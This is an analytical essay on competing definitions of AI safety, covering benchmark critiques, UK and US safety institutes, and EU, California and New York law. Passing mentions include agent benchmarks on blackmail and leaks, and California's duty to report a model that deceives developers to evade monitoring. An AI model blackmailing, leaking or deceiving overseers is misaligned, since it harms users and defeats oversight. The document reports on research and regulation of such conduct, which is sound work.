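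Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good overall, but they see benefits. One is that people who assess risks look at more of a system's effects and at how these interact. Another is that when "safe" can mean many things, a developer making a safety case has to state which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This second benefit depends on somebody insisting on these details, since a developer can also exploit the vagueness and just call the product safe.

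The costs of defining safety broadly include quarrels between factions and uncertainty about who is responsible for what. Some warn that if everything is a safety issue, the term is no longer useful for guiding work. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, is less worried. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", which lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on a precise definition, and values the room this leaves to argue about whose safety is at stake.

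### Where to stop

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending AI safety to psychological harm but not to systemic harm. The University of York group that wrote it includes engineers, philosophers and a lawyer.

Fearnley and colleagues mainly argue that psychological and social harms pose intractable difficulties for existing safety methods. A safety assessment identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe it is, and evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose a company wants to know whether its news-summary program will weaken trust in elections. To identify the risk, its engineers must foresee effects that pass through newspapers, parties and millions of voters. To analyse it, they must separate the program's influence from that of the economy and politicians, which they cannot do by testing the program's outputs. To evaluate it,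 they must decide how much loss of trust is acceptable in return for convenient summaries. Fearnley and colleagues add that systemic harm covers so many undesirable outcomes that including it would overload the discipline.

They think psychological harm is manageable. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to serious mental illness. This low threshold would not make every annoying program unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. Psychologists already have ways to measure distress, and legislators already recognise the harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers social media, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

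The evidence that AI causes such harm is uneven. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave chatbots prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration", 23% of the responses promoted eating disorders. The test did not measure how many people they hurt. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which the company denied. Dora, an automated assistant, holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who studied it warned that if Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner. This is a prediction, but the harm could arise even if the software works exactly as intended. The York group also relies on research into social media, much of which reports associations that can't show whether heavy use makes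 teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use social media more.

The York group's own account reveals a weakness in the argument against assessing systemic harm. Safety engineers once left out environmental damage too, but they learned to assess it by working with specialists from other fields. Like systemic harm, pollution builds up slowly, has many sources and depends on politics. The present difficulty of assessing systemic harm may therefore be a reason to develop better methods.

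The evaluation step is also a problem for harms that aren't systemic. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that the first risk analyses, for nuclear systems, established levels of risk that society accepted, while governments have yet to agree on such levels for AI. They want the public to deliberate about how much harm to human life is acceptable. According to a workshop summary from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, who might contribute to that deliberation.

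### From a toxic chatbot to an unaccountable insurer

To show that engineers could assess psychological harm, Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool for mapping an accident. The analyst builds it in this order:

1. Put an undesired event in the centre, here toxic output from a chatbot.
2. List its causes on the left, such as developers who do not monitor the system enough.
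3. Between the causes and the event, add preventive controls, such as more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output.
4. List the consequences on the right, here minor and major psychological harm.
5. Between the event and the consequences, add reactive controls, such as a limit on how much one person can interact with the chatbot.

More elaborate versions include escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control, such as a user opening a second account to get round the limit. The diagram shows where a cause or a consequence has no control, but it doesn't calculate the risk.

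The York group did not try the method on bias or corporate power. The table lists their example alongside a hiring program that favours men and an insurer that uses software to refuse claims and is accountable to no one.

| Part of the diagram | Toxic chatbot | Biased hiring program | Unaccountable insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little monitoring | Training on past hiring decisions | Customers can't switch, and the rules are secret |
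| Preventive control | Adversarial testing | Comparing pass rates before release | Competition law and disclosure rules |
| Central event | A user receives toxic text | 20% of qualified men pass, but only 16% of equally qualified women | No obvious event |
| Consequence | Psychological harm | Lost jobs and income | Wrong refusals that customers can't contest |
| Reactive control | Limits on use | Human review of rejected applicants | Courts and compensation |

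The method works for much of the hiring case. The central event is a statistic, but an engineer can measure it and act on it. Among 1,000 qualified women, 200 would have passed at the men's rate and only 160 did, so 40 lost a chance of a job. Compensation is difficult because nobody can tell which 40 they were, but the company can still correct the program and reconsider every rejected applicant.

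Bow-tie diagrams work poorly when the consequences feed back into the causes. Women who were not hired will be missing from the records of successful employees, and the next version of the program may learn from those records. A bow-tie runs from left to right, so it cannot show this loop. An analyst could draw a new one for each version, but no single diagram would show the gap growing. The method also handles representational harm poorly. Ten million pictures of surgeons with hardly a woman among them may be harmful, even though one picture of a male surgeon is not an undesired event.

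The insurer is harder still to analyse. An analyst could choose "the insurer refuses a valid claim and the customer can't appeal" as the central event and produce a usable diagram of one danger, but the controls may not be independent. Suppose a regulator and a court each miss 10% of abuses. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of abuses escape both. If the insurer can weaken both with the same lobbying campaign, they may miss the same cases, and then up to 10% escape. An analyst could record the lobbying as an escalation factor. However, the insurer would normally carry out the analysis, and it profits from the event that the analysis is meant to prevent, whereas a chatbot company usually doesn't profit from toxic text.

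The method suits harms that somebody can define as an event, can measure and has a motive to prevent, whether they are psychological or systemic. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may develop over months without a single event to put at the centre of the diagram, while bias in a single lending program is easy to measure.

A test based on distress can also miss injustice. Fearnley and colleagues mention wrongful arrests, false accusations of debt and refusals of care as likely sources of psychological harm. Counting such harm brings some bias and abuse of power back into AI safety, but only to the extent that the victims suffer mentally. A woman who loses out on a job because a program rejected her unfairly feels no distress about the unfairness if she never learns of it.

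### Objections to the wider meaning, and replies

Both York papers quote John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, as a critic of broadening AI safety. After governments at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 signed a declaration that mentioned human rights and the UN's development goals, Tasioulas said that "safety" now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The full comment, in University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more favourable to a broad definition than the quotation suggests. Tasioulas hoped that the wording amounted to an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. Tasioulas criticises the declaration more clearly in Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), calling it a "highly unstructured list of concerns" that somebody still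 has to turn into regulation. To use such a list, regulators need to know which harms to address first.

Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, complained that the same summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. The two remarks are compatible because Mittelstadt was criticising the summit's focus and Tasioulas the text of the declaration.

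Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, objected on practical grounds. He asked readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no agency or profession could manage all that, and that the people who guard against biological weapons probably shouldn't decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are.

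This is a good argument for dividing the work, but it doesn't settle what the whole should be called. In the United States a separate agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with discrimination at work, though both agencies protect workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, told Semafor that the two problems should have different names because people need to think about them differently. Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were widening the term to undermine work against extinction, but offered no evidence.

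Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, disputes the history behind these complaints. Nelson told Semafor that academics and the "trust and safety" teams of technology companies had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow the definition. People worried about extinction also have a claim to the term, which some of them took up around 2015. The two groups probably used the same word for years without paying each other much attention.

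Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had already argued in *Science* in 2023 that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They wanted safety to include risks to human rights, social justice and democracy, because companies use digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of all three. According to Fearnley and Habli, Weidinger and colleagues similarly found that year that evaluations concentrate on technical components, such as data quality and model design, and so miss human and social factors that help determine whether anyone gets hurt.

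Safety engineers should find this second point easy to accept. The York group itself treats safety as a property of a whole system, and says that calling a set of training data "safe" or "unsafe" means nothing without the context of its use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on decades of research on disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to reach a similar conclusion, that reliable components are not enough and analysts have to look at risk in the system as a whole.

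But the replies combine two claims that need different support. The first is that accidents have social causes, such as managers ignoring warnings, and research on disasters supports this well. The second is that safety methods can assess social harms, such as a loss of democratic control. Chernobyl had many organisational causes, but investigators could still look for physical damage. Lazar and Nelson give good reasons to care about damage to democracy, but they don't show that an engineer could estimate its likelihood. The York group gives good reasons to doubt that an engineer could, but those doubts don't justify the rest of the field ignoring such damage.

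### Safety, security and ethics

Fearnley and colleagues do not want the harms they leave out to be neglected, so they assign them to "ethical AI", which deals with social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms as well as physical and psychological ones. They describe safe systems as a subset of ethical systems. But they also reason that a system must be safe to be ethical and that safety is not sufficient, which would make ethical systems a subset of safe ones. They presumably mean that the list of safety harms is part of the longer list of ethical harms.

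Security differs from safety in that the danger comes from an attacker rather than an accident. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether anything has changed. The checksum protects against accidents but does not stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice would instead need a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob. Similarly, a test with ordinary users may show that a chatbot is reliable without showing how it responds when somebody tries to trick it.

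Safety and security affect each other. A hacker who takes over a driverless car can make it crash, and a model's predictable biases can help someone spread disinformation. Measures that serve one can harm the other. For example, if a company explains how its model works, outsiders can find its mistakes more easily, but so can attackers.

When the American and British governments began to present AI safety mainly as a security matter, experts quoted in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) said that a narrow approach might leave out bias. Corporate power fits even less well, because security in this sense protects a company's models and data from attackers but doesn't protect customers from the company itself.

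### Safetywashing

Each side says the other's definition of safety makes safetywashing easy. If safety covers every harm, a company can present almost any product improvement as a safety advance. Limiting safety to the prevention of distant catastrophes lets a company fund research on those while neglecting the people its products hurt now. Lazar and Nelson wrote in 2023 that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

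In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to detect the first kind by testing whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, measure safety or just general ability. They scored several dozen language models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine each model's results into one capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models trained for chat. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

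| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people are likely to prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting tricks written by users to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
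| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed capability, so a developer could improve its "safety" results just by training a larger model. Most of the bias tests avoided this problem because they measured something that did not improve automatically with capability, although critics of the wider meaning of "safety" often give bias as an example of what doesn't belong. One exception was a version of BBQ in which the text supplies the answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result.

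A measure called the Brier score shows how ability can pass for safety. Developers use it to check whether a model knows how far to trust its own answers, and a lower score is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is:

(confidence − share of answers right)² + (share right × share wrong)

- Model A says it is 70% sure and is right 70% of the time: 0² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
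- Model B says it is 100% sure and is right 90% of the time: 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

Although B is overconfident and A is not, B gets the better score because the second term rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on the Brier score, but 0.20 with performance on a measure that uses only the first term.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" blames safetywashing on public relations, on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and on a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. It proposes defining AI safety as research goals that are separable from general progress in capability. That definition is too narrow if the aim is to prevent harm. A more capable medical model may give fewer dangerous answers, and on the broad definition that Harding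 and Kirk-Giannini defend, work done for that purpose is safety research even if it also makes the model more capable. A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability means the problem may shrink without special effort, which is a reason to spend safety money elsewhere.

The models in that study are now old, and later tests measure behaviour more than knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 that can act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The models' scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, though the second figure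 weakened to −0.16 when the study added more models. So developers could not count on a more capable model getting a better safety score on these newer tests.

Wang and colleagues found other faults, however. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models they scored, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. It may have scored well on AgentHarm only because it was too incompetent to do much damage, yet a developer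 could truthfully advertise such a model as the safest of the 18.

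## Which harms governments and laws treat as AI safety

When a government defines AI safety, it decides what its scientists test, which failures companies must report and which research gets public money. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2025 both removed "safety" from the names. Over the same period, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wrote legal definitions. Under the EU's rules, bias in a single hiring program can be a reportable incident. California's main definition covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

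### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing: capabilities that help attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The tests of social effects were to investigate privacy harms, "biased outputs and reasoning", "systemic discrimination", psychological effects, and damage to trust in institutions. The institute also considered building tools to check training data for bias.

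In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". None of the four areas included a test for that, and none mentioned the people who label training data. So the original remit covered two of the four disputed harms, privacy and bias, but not labour or corporate power.

When the UK government launched the institute, it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. It planned to focus the international summit it hosted that month more narrowly, on misuse and loss of control, because it thought existing processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation.

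On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor in the new Labour government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said other government programmes were dealing with bias, including work on AI assurance and a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The letter did not mention privacy.

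Officials played down the change. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025), and Kyle said its work would not change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Hogarth was right about most of the work, since three of the four areas from 2023 concerned attackers, safeguards or control. But the fourth was a public commitment to test for bias, which the government withdrew.

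Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent he was deeply concerned about the decision. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous in military use. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a narrowing focus, but also noted that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

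The institute did not drop every social harm. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon
- other criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape control
- societal resilience, or how well the country copes as AI spreads
- human influence, which includes manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots

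The last of these keeps some psychological harm within the remit. The work on societal resilience, new in 2025, covers threats to economic stability "from changes in the labour market". This could include mass unemployment, but is unlikely to include low pay for data workers, which does not threaten the economy. Neither bias nor privacy has a heading.

The institute chooses its subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to reduce it. Bias could meet the first criterion, because one model may affect millions of applicants. It fits the other two less well, because simple programs also discriminate and universities can study them.

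Which harms a government treats as AI safety affects how much it spends on each. The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than £15 million for grants. In October 2023, the government launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge to address bias and offered up to £400,000, about 0.6% of the institute's annual budget. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because regulators and universities also spend money on bias. But they rarely see a model before its release, while the institute often does.

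Even the institute has this access only because companies allow it. It has no legal power to make them share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). An evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid tests that would embarrass companies, whatever its remit.

The government has since moved further towards security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced work on incidents involving AI agents and on how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Ministers are considering these measures as part of a cyber security bill that protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A reporting scheme based on that bill might cover an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers, but probably not a program ranking the hospital's patients unfairly.

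### The American institute

In 2023, the US Department of Commerce gave its AI Safety Institute the broad task of helping researchers evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". The institute was part of NIST, the standards agency, and followed an executive order by President Biden that also dealt with privacy, discrimination and workers. But its joint testing with other agencies focused on national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce with members from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Security Agency.

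President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025) and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025) described the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. The national-security taskforce continued and had grown by May 2026.

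The list makes more sense as a selection of national-security risks than of "demonstrable" ones. By 2025, researchers had demonstrated bias in AI systems many times, whereas evidence that models could help someone carry out a biological attack was only starting to emerge. A government can defend focusing on national security, but not on the ground that the evidence for the other harms is weaker.

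The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In late September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By November, NIST was calling the centre CAISSI.

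Its recent output follows the 2025 priorities. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on draft guidance on measuring uplift, or how much more people can do with a model than without it.

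### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 summit also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The two editions differ sharply on the disputed harms.

| Harm | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Section under systemic risks | Dropped |
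| Labour | Section on the labour market | Kept, still about jobs and wages |
| Bias | Section under malfunctions | Dropped |
| Market concentration | Section, together with single points of failure | No section of its own |

Neither summary treats the working conditions of data workers as a risk, and both editions use "labour" to mean the effect of automation on employment. The 2025 section on market concentration was also narrower than the worry about unchecked power. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, warned that if hospitals and banks relied on the same few models, one fault could disrupt them all at once. A company could remove that danger by making its models more reliable and still be no more accountable.

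Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Scientists understand these risks least, so they thought a careful review would be most useful there. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. They acknowledge in a footnote that the previous edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They do not mention market concentration there, and in a foreword the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists "concentration of power" among the new edition's subjects.

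In 2025 Bengio listed biased outputs and privacy violations among harms that were "already well established", though researchers had not found widespread privacy violations. The writers' reason for dropping bias was therefore not that they thought it harmless or unproven, and such a report can leave out a harm because the evidence for it is good.

The 2026 edition doesn't apply this reasoning consistently, however. It keeps its section on scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for harm from AI-generated media as robust. If these harms belong in the report because better models make them worse, some privacy harms could belong for the same reason, such as an AI agent working out who wrote an anonymous post.

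Ministers can also choose which parts of a report to use. In a letter of February 2025, Kyle cited the first edition as a warning about loss of control and dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work.

### What the laws cover

The widest official definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of laws protecting "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights". The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an AI hazard. These definitions are not legally binding. The OECD's incident monitor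 relies on news reports, so it is likely to miss harms that journalists do not hear about.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, resembles the OECD's definition but sets a higher bar. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
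- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so an incident can count as serious even if nobody is injured. Providers of "high-risk" systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. High-risk systems include software for hiring people, managing workers and judging who should get credit. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays those for hiring, credit and similar uses until December 2027 at the latest. It does not change the definition of a serious incident.

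The Act uses "systemic risk" as a separate term that applies only to general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

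The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

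The explanatory text at the front of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy among the possible systemic risks. Companies get more practical instructions from a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

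Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives discrimination, privacy and concentration of power as examples. But a company has some freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds. Testing for the social harms in the Act's broad definition is therefore optional in practice.

The term "systemic" has different meanings in these documents. Loss of control is a systemic risk under the EU code. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, and apply "systemic" to the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs.

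California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
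- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. It puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

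The words "single incident" exclude deaths spread across many separate incidents. If a popular chatbot gave wrong advice about drug doses and 60 people died after 60 unrelated conversations, the total would be above 50, but each incident would involve only one death. Bad advice is also not one of the listed behaviours. Under the EU Act, each death could be a serious incident.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Amendments in 2026 changed the term to "catastrophic risk" and brought the definition into line with California's, including its casualty threshold of more than 50 people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72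 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

### The disputed harms under each text

The table applies the definitions to the cases discussed earlier and to an attack with a biological weapon. Some answers depend on how courts and regulators interpret the texts.

| Case | OECD: AI incident | EU: serious incident | EU: systemic risk | California and New York: catastrophic risk |
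|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals private medical records | Yes | Yes, if it breaches data protection law | Possibly, if the fault spreads widely | No |
| A data worker is illegally underpaid | Yes, if the cause is the development of AI | Probably not, as no system failed | No | No |
| A hiring program ranks women lower | Yes | Yes, if it breaches discrimination law | Only if a very capable general model spreads the bias | No |
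| An insurer uses accurate AI to avoid accountability | Only if it breaches someone's rights | Only if it breaches someone's rights | Unlikely for one insurer | No |
| A model helps an attacker release a pathogen that kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the help was expert-level |

A case can meet a definition without creating a duty to report. The data worker's case meets only the OECD's definition, which has no legal force, and only if the low pay breaks a law. If the pay is very low but legal, even that definition may not apply, although the company may still be exploiting the worker. The texts also don't cover the insurer until it wrongs an identifiable person, because they all require an event or an effect, and a company can be unaccountable for years without causing one that anybody notices.

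### Bills before the US Congress

Congress has not yet passed a frontier-AI law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the definitions in California and New York law would still apply.

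The bills differ in how strict they are. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

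All three focus on the most advanced models, so they would do little about a hiring program built on simpler software. The SAFE AI Act might cover more harms than the other two because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent published a patient's records against its developer's wishes, the patient might have a claim against the developer. The rule would not help a customer of the unaccountable insurer, because the insurer's program does what its developer and the insurer intend.

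### Narrow laws and what they miss

One argument for a narrow law is that it is easier to enforce. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives expert help with a nerve agent. If the law instead covers harm to "society as a whole", the developer has much less idea of what to measure, and a regulator has a weak basis for a fine. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and it is unfair to punish a company for missing a target that nobody can describe. The EU's experience supports this argument, because its lawmakers began with a broad definition, but the code's drafters had to choose a short list of harms before companies could use it.

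Other laws also cover many of the excluded harms. A company that leaks medical records may break data protection law, one that ranks women lower may break discrimination law, and the EU has a separate law on platform work. Regulators in these areas know their subjects, and a new AI agency could duplicate their work or contradict it. Governments also have a particular advantage with weapons. A university can test a chatbot for bias without a security clearance, but the British policy paper of 2023 pointed out that only governments can run some national-security tests, because these depend on very sensitive knowledge.

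But a law that covers a harm may not apply to the company best able to prevent it. If a hiring program discriminates, the applicant's claim is usually against the employer. The employer may be unable to find the fault, and the developer, who could find it, has no duty to look. Data workers are often in a different country from the company that benefits from their work, so the labour law of the company's country doesn't cover them. Existing laws might not require the insurer to give anyone an explanation.

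Enforcing existing laws also requires evidence. An applicant who never learns that a program marked her down can't sue, and an equality regulator can't investigate a model it has never seen. Public testing could supply some of this evidence, and it needs no legal threshold, since an institute that finds bias can publish the result. Britain's institute stopped focusing on bias, but that didn't make any discrimination law easier to enforce. The argument from enforcement therefore justifies a narrow list of offences much better than a narrow programme of research.

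Reporting rules should also be wider than the rules that let a government block a model. A report is a small burden for a company, and if the law required one only after 50 casualties, regulators would receive no reports in most years. California avoids part of this problem by also requiring developers to report a loss of control that injures even one person, and a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have no similar duty to report a test in which a model turned down qualified women.

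## Data protection and privacy

Data protection law covers many harms that the new AI laws leave out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so European regulators could already fine chatbot developers when ChatGPT appeared. Those regulators have achieved less with the GDPR than many of them expected in 2023. The law also only loosely matches what people object to when they say a company has invaded their privacy.

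### Privacy, data protection and data security

Privacy is the interest people have in who watches them, who knows things about them and what others do with that knowledge. Data protection consists of rules for handling personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must also tell people how it uses their data, and it must often correct or erase the data on request. Data security means keeping data away from people who have no right to see, change or destroy it.

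Security, data protection and privacy can fail separately. A clinic that encrypts its patient records and then trains a marketing program on them without a legal basis has sound security but breaks data protection rules. If a receptionist gossips about someone in the waiting room, that patient loses privacy even though no record is involved. A company can formally comply with the rules by getting people to accept terms that hardly anyone reads, then learn far more about them than they would like.

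### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information is seldom simply private or public. Each social setting has norms about who may pass what to whom, and a flow of information invades privacy when it breaks them. Nissenbaum later described a flow by five features:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
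- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, or the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or for payment

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she is depressed. If the doctor writes to a specialist about it, the information reaches a new recipient, but the flow still fits the norms of medicine. The clinic would break those norms if it sold the letter to an insurer. The theory also explains why people object when a developer copies their public posts. Someone who describes her depression on a public support forum is writing for other people with depression, and copying her post into a training dataset sends it to a different recipient on different terms.

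Nissenbaum's theory works less well where norms haven't settled. People disagree about whether a chatbot is more like a diary, a friend or a search engine. Existing norms can also be bad ones, such as a custom of keeping quiet about violence at home. Nissenbaum replies that a new flow of information may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

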